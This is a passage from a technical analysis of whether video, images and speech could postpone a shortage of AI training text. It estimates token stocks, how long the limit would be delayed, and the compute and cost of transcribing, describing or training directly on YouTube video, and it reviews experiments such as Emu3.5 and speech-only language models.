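Many podcasters also post their episodes as videos, and audiobooks repeat printed text. Adding separate totals for text, video and sound therefore counts some material two or three times.

### From tripling the data to a tenfold increase

In the summary of its August study, Epoch AI said that images, video and sound could plausibly triple the data available for training. Its central figures give a smaller increase. Images and video add 400 trillion tokens to 500 trillion of text, which makes 1.8 times as much data, and sound brings the total to at most twice as much. Tripling would require images and video each to contribute as much as text. Epoch AI described them that way, but its figure for each was less than half its figure for text.

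The study's full range for all human data in 2030 runs from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI illustrates the upper end with generous values for every input. It starts with 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, which makes 6,000 trillion. It then doubles this for growth by 2030, keeps a fifth after filtering, and trains on the result ten times:

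6,000 trillion × 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 24,000 trillion

The estimate counts all ten passes in full, as if a model learned as much from the tenth as from the first. Villalobos and colleagues had capped the gain from repetition at fivefold, and applying that cap would halve the total.

In its September 2025 report for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI again raised its estimate of the possible gain, saying that multimodal data (pictures, video and sound) might increase the public stock tenfold or more, based on existing ways of turning such data into tokens. It did not show the calculation, but the conversion rate can be worked out from the earlier counts. A tenfold increase on 500 trillion tokens of text requires another 4,500 trillion. Divided among 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, that is 225 tokens per image or second, ten times the previous year's rate and close to the top of that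 year's range.

Encoders that use hundreds of tokens per picture are therefore enough to produce the higher figure, even with no additional video. Epoch AI also said the figure holds only if training on such data brings comparable gains in useful abilities, and noted that models at the time were still worse than people at answering fairly simple questions about pictures.

### How long video would postpone the limit

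Suppose training sets grow by a factor of g each year. Text alone runs out when they reach the stock of text, S. With an added stock V, they can grow until they reach S + V, which takes longer by

delay in years = ln(1 + V/S) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The current size of training sets cancels out, so the formula does not depend on when the shortage begins. It does assume that a token equivalent of video is worth as much as a token of text, and that the same share of both survives filtering.

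At the growth rate of 2.4 in the 2024 forecast, ln(g) is 0.875. With 500 trillion tokens of text, adding all the speech on YouTube would delay the limit by ln(1.05) / 0.875 = 0.056 years, or about three weeks. Adding video at 22 tokens a second would delay it by ln(1.44) / 0.875 = 0.42 years, or five months. Tripling the data would delay it by 15 months.

The other growth rates in the table come from more recent evidence. Epoch AI's trends page puts the historical growth of language datasets at 3.7 times a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If training compute grew only that fast, compute-optimal training sets would grow more slowly, by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6, a year. The last column shows the largest compute-optimal training run that the combined data would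 support. With text alone, that run would use 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

| Added to 500 trillion tokens of text | Total data, compared with text alone | Delay at 3.7 times a year | Delay at 2.4 times a year | Delay at 1.6 times a year | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All speech on YouTube, 25 trillion | 1.05 | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 8.3 × 10^28 |
| Video in the August estimate, 220 trillion | 1.44 | 3 months | 5 months | 10 months | 1.6 × 10^29 |
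| Video and images in the August estimate, 400 trillion | 1.8 | 5 months | 8 months | 15 months | 2.4 × 10^29 |
| Tripling, 1,000 trillion | 3 | 10 months | 15 months | 29 months | 6.8 × 10^29 |
| Video in the June estimate, 1,350 trillion | 3.7 | 12 months | 18 months | 34 months | 1.0 × 10^30 |
| Tenfold increase, 4,500 trillion | 10 | 21 months | 32 months | 60 months | 7.5 × 10^30 |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the token stock, so estimates of the delay differ less than estimates of the stock. The tenfold increase adds 180 times as many tokens as the speech on YouTube, but the delay is only about 47 times as long. At 2 to 290 tokens a second, 10 trillion seconds of video would delay the shortage by between 16 days and 26 months if data use grows 2.4-fold a year.

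The formula agrees reasonably well with the delays that Villalobos and colleagues calculated for private text. They expected instant messages, which would increase the stock by half, to postpone the limit by less than a year, and the formula gives five and a half months. Closed platforms and messages together would roughly triple a high estimate of web text. They expected this to postpone the limit by about a year and a half, and the formula gives 15 months.

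Neither the estimate of 500 trillion text tokens nor the estimates for video exclude low-quality data. Filtering both makes little difference to the result for speech. Adding the 0.8 to 6 trillion usable speech tokens estimated earlier to 100 trillion tokens of filtered web text would delay the point at which text runs short by between three days and three and a half weeks.

The growth rate of training data is the other large uncertainty. Disclosed training sets grew from around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 33–35 trillion in 2026, or 1.8 to 1.9 times a year, which lies between the two slower cases. Training compute for leading language models has grown faster, at about five times a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI. Under compute-optimal training, that implies that data grows by √5, or about 2.2 times a year, which makes the delays about 9% longer than growth of 2.4 times a year would.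 Slower growth makes any given amount of video last longer, but it also makes text last longer, so developers would need the video later.

Adding video increases the largest possible training run by a greater factor than it increases the data, because compute rises with the square of the data. Adding the August estimate of 220 trillion tokens would double the compute of that run, and tripling the data would raise it ninefold. Epoch AI's claim that images and video would allow runs ten times larger therefore fits a tripling of the data, but its figure of 400 trillion extra tokens would allow only 3.2 times as much compute.

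That extra room matters only if other limits on training allow runs large enough to use it. Epoch AI concluded in its August study that power and chips would allow runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, 400 times the size of Grok 4, the largest known run in its listing. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of that size needs 816 trillion tokens, 316 trillion more than text alone can supply. In the August estimate, video would cover about two-thirds of that gap, and video and images together would close it. For sparse models, the ratio of 240 tokens per active parameter discussed earlier would raise the requirement to about 2,800 trillion tokens, which even tripling the data would not meet.

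Developers would also have to change the mix of data they train on. At the time of the August study, images made up 10% to 40% of the data for models that handled both text and images. At those shares, developers could add 56 to 333 trillion tokens of visual data to 500 trillion tokens of text, which would delay a data shortage by six weeks to seven months if training sets grew 2.4-fold a year. If non-text data tripled the size of the training set, it would make up two-thirds of the total. A developer might accept that for a model meant to understand or generate video, but would need good evidence before doing it to improve a model's writing or reasoning.

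Repeating text and generating it are the main alternatives, and both look at least as promising on these numbers. Villalobos and colleagues allow for a three- to fivefold gain from repetition, which is worth 15 to 22 months if data use grows 2.4-fold a year, although their forecast already includes it. Synthetic data has no fixed stock. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day, which at 1.25 tokens a word is 46 trillion tokens a year, nearly twice as much as all the speech on YouTube. (Epoch AI later gave the same number in tokens, which would make it 37 trillion a year.) Most of that output would be poor training data, and models trained repeatedly on their own writing can lose variety and accuracy. Producing better data takes more compute. Epoch AI calculated that if a model reasons step by step to write the training data for a successor with ten times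 its training compute, the writing takes about as much compute as the training, which doubles the total. With training compute growing fivefold a year, developers would make up for that doubling in about five months, the same length of time that 220 trillion tokens of video would delay a data shortage.

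## The cost of transcribing, describing and training on an hour of video

A developer can transcribe a video's speech, have a model describe its pictures in text, or train directly on its frames and sound. The compute needed for the same hour of video varies about a hundredfold across these methods, a difference that token counts don't capture.

The calculations below all assume a model with 100 billion active parameters, about twice as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also assume that someone talks for the whole hour of video, which gives 10,500 transcript tokens.

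To convert FLOP into dollars, we need a chip's speed and hourly price. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 72 days. That is about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second per chip, or 40% of the H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, a dollar buys about 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP.

### Compute for a transcript

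*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of Whisper in enough detail to estimate the compute needed to transcribe an hour of audio. The largest version has 1.55 billion parameters, divided between an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the text. Each has 32 layers with a width of 1,280.

Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments, so an hour has 120 of them. It measures the sound every 10 milliseconds, which gives 3,000 slices per segment, and then halves that number, so the encoder processes 1,500 positions per segment, or 180,000 per hour. Transcription requires two operations per parameter for each position, instead of the six required for training.

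1. A standard encoder layer has about 12 × 1,280² parameters, so 32 layers have about 629 million. Running them on 180,000 positions takes 2 × 629 million × 180,000 = 2.3 × 10^14 FLOP.
2. The encoder also compares every position in a segment with every other one, a step known as attention. This takes 4 × 1,500² × 1,280 × 32 × 120 = 4.4 × 10^13 FLOP.
3. The decoder prepares the encoder's output for use in each of its own layers, which takes another 3.8 × 10^13.
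4. Writing 10,500 tokens with the remaining 0.92 billion parameters takes 1.9 × 10^13.

The total is about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per hour of audio. For YouTube's 2.4 billion hours, that comes to 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for training GPT-4.

The encoder uses most of the compute, and it uses the same amount whether or not anyone is speaking. Whisper can mark a segment as containing no speech, but only after processing it. Running a small voice activity detector first, like the one in Granary, would avoid much of the processing of segments without speech. If people speak for 30% to 60% of the time, this could cut compute by up to 40% to 70%.

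Training the example model on the transcript takes much more compute than producing it:

6 × 100 billion × 10,500 = 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP

Transcription therefore adds only about 5% to the compute needed for training. The proportion is higher if the developer discards most of the text. With a speech share of 45% and a usable share of 20%, an average hour of video yields 945 tokens, and training on them takes 5.7 × 10^14 FLOP. If Whisper processed the whole hour, transcription would take more than half as much compute as training.

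### Speed and price of speech recognition

FLOP are a poor guide to how long transcription takes, because chips run some programs much more efficiently than others. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) timed dozens of open speech recognition programs on an Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100. The word error rates below are averages for English, and the last column is 2.4 billion hours divided by the speed.

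| Program | Word error rate | Hours of audio per chip-hour | Languages | Chip-hours for all of YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.6% | 418 | 1 | 5.7 million |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.3% | 3,333 | 25 | 720,000 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 7.4% | 146 | 99 | 16.5 million |
| FastConformer CTC Large | 9.0% | 6,399 | 1 | 375,000 |

NVIDIA's Parakeet is 23 times as fast as Whisper and makes fewer mistakes in English. With as many chips as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, Parakeet could transcribe all of YouTube in about two days, while Whisper would need six weeks. But Parakeet handles only 25 languages, so a developer would still need a slower program for many of the languages on YouTube. In the leaderboard's tests on five languages other than English, Whisper also had lower error rates in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

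Whisper's speed implies that it performs only about 13 trillion operations a second, around 4% of an A100's peak. A likely reason is that its decoder writes one token at a time, so the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Parakeet's decoder is much lighter and predicts how long each token lasts, which lets it skip ahead in the recording. Whisper may run faster on whole videos than in these tests, because it pads any clip shorter than 30 seconds to that length.

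The 2022 estimate of just under $2 million to transcribe 5% of YouTube with Whisper was based on a price of $20 per 1,000 hours of audio, which came from early tests on an A100 rented through Google Colab. At that price, all 2.4 billion hours would have cost $48 million. At $2 per chip-hour, Parakeet costs 0.06 cents per hour of audio, or $1.4 million for all of YouTube. That is less than the 2022 estimate for 5% of the site, at least for the languages Parakeet handles.

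Commercial services charge far more. The next table lists their prices in cents per hour, converted from dollars per 1,000 minutes in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, a comparison of services available in late 2026.

| Service | Word error rate | Speed, times real time | Price per hour | All of YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepAudio 2.5 ASR | 4.7% | 136 | 2.2 cents | $53 million |
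| Whisper Large v3 Turbo, run by Groq | 4.6% | 400 | 4.0 cents | $96 million |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3, run by Together AI | 4.5% | 628 | 9.0 cents | $216 million |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | 2.0% | 342 | 10 cents | $240 million |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v3 | 1.9% | 56 | 20 cents | $480 million |
| Google Chirp 3 | 4.3% | 31 | 96 cents | $2.3 billion |

Together AI charges about 150 times as much for Parakeet as the chip time in the leaderboard test would cost. Its price also covers support, profit and chips that sit idle so that customers get quick answers. A developer with its own chips can queue millions of recordings and keep every chip busy, so the compute cost is the better guide for a project of this size.

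The top services make less than half as many errors as Whisper or Parakeet on this test. But half of the test comes from a set of recordings called AgentTalk, and the rest is speeches in the European Parliament and company earnings calls. None of these are much like a phone video of a family party, where Whisper's error rate was many times higher. A developer who wanted the best transcripts might run a cheap program on every video and an expensive one on the few per cent worth keeping. At 10 cents an hour, transcribing 5% of YouTube with the expensive program would cost $12 million.

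Microsoft's 10-cent price may not last. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) describes it as a limited-time offer until the end of the year. The title is also overstated, since Artificial Analysis' later table lists several cheaper services, at least two faster ones, and two with lower error rates. Microsoft AI put its model at ten times the speed of OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe, but the ratio in the later table is just over five.

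### Tokens per second in current models

Transcription reduces a second of talk to about 2.9 tokens. Models that take in video directly use many more. Google publishes the numbers for Gemini because it charges customers by the token, but three of its guides differ slightly:

| Guide | Tokens per frame | Sound, tokens per second | Total per second at one frame a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's *Media resolution*, default setting | 70 | 25 | 95 |
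| The same guide, high setting | 280 | 25 | 305 |
| Google's *Video understanding*, default setting | 66 | 32 | about 100 |
| The same guide, high setting | 258 | 32 | about 300 |
| Google's *Understand and count tokens* | 263 per second of video | 32 | 295 if the 263 excludes sound |

The first guide's figures are for the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 families. The other guides may include figures from older models, since they give 258 tokens for a small image and 32 for a second of audio. The totals still agree well enough for this purpose, at about 100 tokens per second of video for ordinary use and 300 for fine detail.

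Google considers 70 tokens a frame enough to recognise and describe most actions, and recommends 280 when the model has to read dense text or see small details. Transcripts of the lectures discussed earlier leave out the equations on the board, and a developer who wants them has to use 280 tokens a frame.

All these rates apply when a customer gives Gemini a video and asks a question about it. Google could use a different rate in training. The rates also measure how much the model has to process, not how much video is worth as data, which Epoch AI estimated using token equivalents.

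### Training on frames and sound

At 300 tokens a second, an hour of video contains 1.08 million tokens, or 103 times as many as the transcript. The compute for training rises by the same factor:

6 × 100 billion × 1.08 million = 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP

This costs about 90 cents per hour of video, compared with 0.9 cents for training on the transcript. For all 2.4 billion hours, the total is 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP and $2.2 billion. At the default rate of 95 tokens a second, the total falls to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP and $680 million.

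One pass through YouTube at the default rate would need about as much compute as the largest known training run, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A pass at 300 tokens a second would need about three times as much. Training the same 100-billion-parameter model once on all 510 trillion tokens of unfiltered web text would take 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest developers could therefore train on all of YouTube, but they would have to give up a lot of other training.

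The choice of model size keeps these figures fairly low. At 300 tokens a second, YouTube comes to about 2,600 trillion tokens, which is 26,000 for each active parameter in the example. If the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter held for video, the compute-optimal model would have 130 trillion parameters, and training it would take

0.3 × (2.6 × 10^15)² = 2 × 10^30 FLOP

or ten times what Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. The rule comes from experiments on text, and there is little reason to expect the same ratio for a stream in which most frames repeat the one before.

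The formula 6ND also leaves out attention, which takes a lot of compute for long sequences because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Suppose the example model is dense, with 80 layers and a width of 10,240, which makes about 100 billion parameters. If it took in an hour of video as a single sequence of 1.08 million tokens, ordinary attention would add almost nine times the compute given by the formula. With one-minute clips, attention would add only about 15%, but the model couldn't learn how the end of a lecture depends on the beginning. Many developers now use attention methods that skip most of the comparisons, so long sequences would probably add less compute than this in practice.

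It makes sense for a developer to transcribe every video first and use the text to choose which ones to train on, because transcribing a video with Whisper takes about 0.05% of the compute needed to train on it at 300 tokens a second. Training on the best 5% of YouTube at that rate would take 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. This method would miss good videos in which nobody speaks, such as a silent demonstration of how to repair a bicycle, even though a transcript can't substitute for them.

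### Fewer frames and stronger compression

Developers can lower the number of tokens by processing fewer frames or by using fewer tokens for each frame. Google lets customers set their own frame rate, and its video guide gives one frame every two seconds as an example. The compact 2024 image encoder described earlier reduces a small picture to 32 tokens. The table combines these options with Google's 25 tokens a second for sound.

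| Pictures | Tokens per second, with sound | Compared with the transcript | FLOP per hour | All of YouTube, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 tokens, every second | 305 | 105 times | 6.6 × 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 70 tokens, every second | 95 | 33 times | 2.1 × 10^17 | 4.9 × 10^26 |
| 70 tokens, every two seconds | 60 | 21 times | 1.3 × 10^17 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 32 tokens, every second | 57 | 20 times | 1.2 × 10^17 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
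| 70 tokens, every ten seconds | 32 | 11 times | 6.9 × 10^16 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| No pictures | 25 | 9 times | 5.4 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

Reducing the number of picture tokens soon stops saving much, because the sound takes 25 tokens a second regardless. At one frame every ten seconds, sound accounts for more than three-quarters of the tokens. Training on the sound alone costs nearly nine times as much as training on the transcript, so a developer who wants only the words should still transcribe them.

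The right frame rate depends on the video. A slide that stays up for a minute needs only one frame, ideally at the high setting, while a video of someone tying a knot may need several a second. Google warns that one frame a second can miss details in fast action.

When several frames are nearly identical, an encoder that compresses them together can store the common background once and use the remaining tokens for what moved. Fitting four frames into the 70 tokens that Google uses for one would cut the pictures to 17.5 tokens a second and the total to 42.5, less than half the default rate, but fast movement and small print would probably suffer first.

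Several Gemini models also have what Google calls an agentic mode, in which the model reads the transcript, selects the relevant moments and loads only those frames. In the ordinary mode, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens*, a 90-minute lecture fills the model's input with about 5,400 frames before it answers. Google reports up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and about 7% higher quality for agentic mode. The maximum saving would reduce an hour of video at the default rate to about 41,000 tokens, only four times as many as the transcript.

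That saving would be hard to match in training. The model can skip most of a video because it is answering a specific question, but developers building a training set don't know in advance which questions the data will need to help answer. They could still select frames to some extent, for example by keeping extra ones where the speaker points to something or the picture changes.

### Describing the pictures in text

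A developer can use an existing model to describe the frames in writing, then train on the descriptions instead of the frames. Suppose the model processes one frame a second at 70 tokens each, without the sound, and generates a 20-word sentence for every ten seconds of video. For an hour of video, it processes 252,000 tokens and generates 9,000, nearly as many as the transcript contains.

With a model of 100 billion active parameters, and no training involved, describing the hour takes

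2 × 100 billion × (252,000 + 9,000) = 5.2 × 10^16 FLOP

Training on the 9,000 tokens takes another 5.4 × 10^15 FLOP, for a total of 5.8 × 10^16. That is a little over a quarter of the compute needed for direct training at the default rate, and nearly nine times the compute needed for the transcript route. Part of the saving over direct training comes from leaving out the sound.

The model that writes the descriptions can be smaller than the one the developer is training. If it has 10 billion active parameters, the total falls to 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP per hour of video, or 2.5 × 10^25 for all of YouTube, which is only about 60% more than transcribing and training on the transcripts takes. A smaller model will probably make more mistakes and leave out more of what a person would notice.

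Google Cloud charges for frames by the token, so the same hour has a market price. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is among the cheapest models, at $0.125 per million tokens of video and $0.75 per million tokens of text when customers accept a delay:

0.252 × $0.125 + 0.009 × $0.75 = 3.8 cents

For all of YouTube, that would be $92 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs about 11 cents an hour on the same terms, or $270 million for all of YouTube, and Google plans to double its price in January 2027. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's frontier model, costs $1.19 an hour, or $2.9 billion in total, at the standard price that applies from December 2026. Google also charges for the text a model writes while reasoning, which could raise all three costs. At Argon's price, describing an hour of video costs more than training the example model directly on it at 300 tokens a second.

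These sums leave out the compute a developer saves by reusing descriptions and transcripts. After making them once, the developer can use them for every later model, or for several passes through the data, and each use takes only the compute needed to train on short text. Training directly on video takes the full amount of compute each time. At the default rate, training three models directly takes 6.2 × 10^17 FLOP per hour of video, while describing the hour once and training all three on the text takes 6.8 × 10^16, a ninth as much.

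At 9,000 tokens an hour, descriptions of all of YouTube would add 22 trillion tokens, close to the ceiling of 25 trillion for speech. But the developer chooses how long the descriptions are, and asking for 40 words every ten seconds would double the 22 trillion without capturing any new events. The text is also synthetic, so it contains the describing model's mistakes and omits anything that model fails to recognise.

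### Download, storage and decoding

The files themselves vary greatly in size. Compressed sound at 64 kilobits a second, a typical rate for speech and music online, takes 28.8 megabytes an hour. For all of YouTube, this comes to

2.4 billion × 28.8 megabytes = 69 petabytes

where a petabyte is a million gigabytes. Video at about 1 gigabyte an hour, the figure Epoch AI used, would take 2.4 exabytes, or 2,400 petabytes. By contrast, the transcripts would fill at most 111 terabytes, at 4.4 bytes per token, and would fit on six 20-terabyte hard drives.

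At an illustrative disk price of $20 per terabyte, storing one copy of the sound would cost $1.4 million and one copy of the video $48 million. Storing the sound would cost about as much as the chip time to transcribe it with Parakeet. Storing the video would add only 2% to 7% to the compute cost of training on it directly. The developer can delete each file after transcribing it, so transcription needs little permanent storage, but direct training needs the video again for every model.

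Downloading everything in 90 days would take a steady 71 gigabits a second for the sound and 2.5 terabits a second for the video. Large data centres can handle both, so YouTube's blocks on automated requests are a greater obstacle than bandwidth for Google's competitors.

Getting data to the chips fast enough is a problem mainly for transcription. A chip running Parakeet transcribes 3,333 hours of audio an hour, so it must read about 27 megabytes of compressed sound a second. If it had to read full video files instead, it would need more than 900 megabytes a second, and thousands of chips would put a heavy load on the storage system. For transcribing YouTube, it is therefore better to fetch or extract the sound first. Direct training needs only about 2 megabytes a second per chip, because at the speed assumed here a chip handles about seven hours of video an hour at the default rate and two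 at the high rate.

Before a model can use a video, a program has to decode the compressed file into pictures. Even at one frame a second, the program may have to decode 30 frames to get each one it needs, because most frames are stored only as changes from their neighbours. To reduce this work, it can use only the complete frames that the file contains every few seconds, if the exact moment doesn't matter. Developers can also store the tokens to avoid decoding the video again. At two bytes each, the tokens of an hour at the high rate take 2.2 megabytes, less than the sound file. Two bytes are enough only if the encoder chooses each token from a fixed codebook. Other encoders produce a long list of numbers for each token. At 5,000 two-byte numbers per token, the same hour would take 10.8 gigabytes, more than ten times the size of the original video.

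### The three routes compared

The table gives the compute and chip cost of each route for one pass through the data, using a model with 100 billion active parameters and chips at $2 an hour. The figures are for continuous speech, with Whisper producing the transcripts and the 100-billion-parameter model producing the descriptions. They exclude storage, decoding and the extra attention compute for long sequences. Using Parakeet instead of Whisper would cut the cost of the transcript route to 0.9 cents per hour of video, or $22 million for all of YouTube.

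| | Transcribe the speech | Describe the frames | Train directly, 95 tokens a second | Train directly, 300 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to train on, per hour | 10,500 | 9,000 | 342,000 | 1.08 million |
| FLOP to produce the text, per hour | 3.3 × 10^14 | 5.2 × 10^16 | none | none |
| FLOP to train, per hour | 6.3 × 10^15 | 5.4 × 10^15 | 2.1 × 10^17 | 6.5 × 10^17 |
| Total cost per hour | 2.2 cents | 8 cents | 28 cents | 90 cents |
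| All of YouTube, FLOP | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 4.9 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| All of YouTube, cost | $54 million | $190 million | $680 million | $2.2 billion |
| Files to obtain | 69 petabytes | 2.4 exabytes | 2.4 exabytes | 2.4 exabytes |

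## Experiments that train models on video and speech

Training the example model on an hour of video at 300 tokens a second costs about 40 times as much as transcribing the speech and training on the text. The extra cost makes sense only if the model learns something from the pictures and sound that the transcript leaves out. Even then, the model can get better at answering questions about images without getting better at writing or reasoning, in which case the video has not made up for a developer's shortage of text.

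### Emu3.5, trained mostly on frames and transcripts

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) trained Emu3.5, a model with 34 billion parameters, mainly on online video. *Emu3.5* (2025) reports that BAAI collected 63 million videos averaging 6.5 minutes, or about 6.8 million hours in total. That is nearly seven times the million hours OpenAI reportedly transcribed for GPT-4, but equal to only 0.3% of the public video on YouTube.

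BAAI turned each video into a single sequence of pictures and words:

1. A program splits the video into scenes. It takes the middle frame of a short scene and several evenly spaced frames from a longer one, which works out at one frame every 3.7 seconds on average.
2. Whisper transcribes the sound and records the time of each word.
3. Another program divides the transcript into phrases at pauses and grammatical breaks.
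4. The frames and phrases go into one sequence in order of time, so each phrase sits next to the pictures that were on screen when someone said it.

An image encoder converts each frame into tokens from a codebook of 131,072 entries. It uses up to 1,024 tokens a frame in the first training stage, which covers about 10 trillion tokens, and between 1,024 and 4,096 in the second. The model learns to predict the next token, whether it is text or image. Errors on image tokens count half as much as errors on text tokens, so that images don't dominate training.

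Pictures still make up nearly all of the video data. At the average frame rate and 1,024 tokens a frame, the collection holds

6.8 million × 3,600 × 0.27 × 1,024 = 6.8 trillion picture tokens

BAAI trained Emu3.5 on 13.8 trillion tokens. Video sequences supplied 55% of these and ordinary text about a fifth, or 2.7 trillion. Most of the rest came from captioned images and clips. Even if someone talks throughout every video, the transcripts contain at most 71 billion tokens, about 1% of the tokens in the video sequences. The training data included nearly 40 times as much ordinary text as the transcripts could contain.

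BAAI also filtered out "talking-head" videos, in which a person mostly speaks to the camera. These offer little to a model learning from pictures, though a developer collecting transcripts would probably want them first. In the second training stage, a language model scored the transcripts and BAAI kept only the higher-scoring ones.

The training sequences are short compared with the videos. Each holds at most 32,768 tokens, or about two minutes of video at 1,024 tokens a frame and 30 seconds at 4,096. The model could therefore rarely connect the end of a lecture with its beginning.

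BAAI's results don't show whether the video improved the model's language. Emu3.5 started from Qwen3, a language model already trained on text, and BAAI did not train a version without video for comparison. The published experiments test image generation, image editing, illustrated stories and instructions, exploration of imaginary places, and robot tasks, but none tests language alone. BAAI says it included the 2.7 trillion tokens of ordinary text to preserve the model's language ability, so it evidently did not rely on the transcripts for that.

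The model did learn to produce coherent sequences of images. In comparisons judged by ChatGPT, Emu3.5 beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on 67% of robot tasks and lost on 31%. On illustrated stories, it won 49% and lost 41%. Its prediction error on nine held-out collections of mixed pictures and text kept falling throughout the first 10 trillion tokens of training, so more data of this kind was still helping it predict similar material.

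### Speech models that never see text

Emu3.5 receives speech only as text transcribed by Whisper. Some readers of the 2022 Whisper estimate had suggested training directly on the audio. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (Cuervo and Marxer, 2024) measured how well that works, using more than 50 speech-only models with 20 million to 823 million parameters, trained on 160,000 hours of English recordings.

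A speech encoder divides the sound into 25 slices a second and gives each slice one of 500 codes. The language model learns to predict the next code without any text. The recordings came to 10.9 billion tokens, about 6.5 times as many as their transcripts would contain at 10,500 text tokens per hour of speech.

Cuervo and Marxer used three tests of language ability. In each, the model has to give a higher probability to the better of two options, so guessing scores 50%. The first pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. The second pairs the real ending of a short story with an ending from an unrelated story. In the third, the false ending is on the right topic but makes less sense.

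On each test, the score rose as a power of the training compute, with a smaller exponent for speech than for text. The last two columns below show how much a speech model's compute must increase to match the improvement a text model gets from doubling its compute or increasing it tenfold.

| Test | Power for text | Power for speech | Ratio | To match a doubling for text | To match a tenfold increase for text |
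|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | 3.14 | 9 times | 1,400 times |
| Story topic | 0.039 | 0.025 | 1.56 | 3 times | 36 times |
| Story sense | 0.046 | 0.017 | 2.7 | 6.5 times | 500 times |

To make the same improvement as a text model, a speech model needs the text model's increase in compute raised to the power of the ratio, so the gap widens as the improvement gets larger. For grammar, where the ratio is 3.14, a tenfold increase in compute for text corresponds to an increase of 10^3.14, or about 1,400-fold, for speech. Cuervo and Marxer are referring to this case when they say in summary that speech models improve "up to three orders of magnitude more slowly".

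Some of the gap may arise because the text models learned from a broad mixture of writing, while the speech models learned mostly from audiobooks, parliamentary speeches and talks. The powers also come from fairly small models and could change at larger sizes. But the differences are so large that a developer who wants language ability should transcribe speech before training on it.

Speech data did remain useful when repeated. By the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues developed for repeated text, extra passes can add at most the equivalent of about 26 times the original data for speech, compared with 16 times for text. Approaching either limit would take a very large number of passes.

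### Adding text and synthetic speech

Cuervo and Marxer used a speech synthesizer to read out a collection of computer-written children's stories, which made up 72,000 of their 160,000 hours of speech. Speech models trained on these recordings did clearly better on the two story tests than models trained on the same amount of audiobooks. The models could process only about a dozen sentences at a time, enough for a whole short story but not for a chapter of a novel.

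This result gives little support for using natural recordings as a source of new data. The best training material for the speech models was computer-generated stories converted to synthetic speech, and a text model could have used the same stories with far less compute.

Other researchers tried starting from a text model or mixing text with the speech. Cuervo and Marxer list these scores alongside their own:

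| Model | Training data | Parameters | Tokens | Grammar | Story topic | Story sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuervo and Marxer's best | Speech | 823 million | 82 billion | 61.3% | 78.0% | 56.7% |
| Speech-only comparison model, 2024 | Speech | 7 billion | 100 billion | 58.0% | 72.9% | 54.8% |
| TWIST | Speech, starting from a text model | 13 billion | 36 billion | 59.2% | 76.4% | 55.4% |
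| Spirit-LM | Speech and text, starting from a text model | 7 billion | 100 billion | 58.3% | 82.9% | 61.0% |
| Pythia | Text | 6.9 billion | 300 billion | 80.0% | 97.5% | 76.2% |

The second and fourth rows are the most useful to compare, because the same group trained both models at the same size and on the same number of tokens. Using text raised the score by 10 points on story topics and by 6 on story sense, but by only 0.3 on grammar. Spirit-LM still scored far below Pythia, a text model of about the same size trained on three times as many tokens.

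Most later speech models begin with a capable text model and add sound to it. They can then answer spoken questions about a wide range of subjects, though usually less accurately than the original text model. *S³-Bench* (2026) compares such systems on scientific questions. Nearly all of them scored lower than their text models, by over 10% for VITA-Audio and MiMo-Audio and over 5% for the others. The models may have lost less knowledge than these drops suggest, because they can also mishear spoken questions, especially those with technical terms or abbreviations. There is no sign that adding sound improved their grasp of science.

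### Raw video added to a language model

A fairer test of video compares two copies of the same model, only one of them trained on video. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran this test with Qwen3-1.7B, a small version of the model that BAAI used. They wanted a way around the shortage of text, and cited Epoch AI's June 2024 estimate of the stock of video.

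One experiment trained a model on 7 million clips of 16 frames each, taken from YouTube videos at one frame every five seconds. Each clip covers 80 seconds, for a total of about 155,000 hours. At 576 tokens a frame, this made 64.4 billion image tokens. The data included no captions or transcripts. The model learned to predict the next patch of a picture, represented as a list of numbers, from all the patches before it.

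Neither copy could answer questions about pictures yet, so the researchers trained both on the same 3.9 million images with written questions and answers. They then tested both on video, images and text.

| Test | Original text model | Image training only | Video, then image training |
|---|---|---|---|
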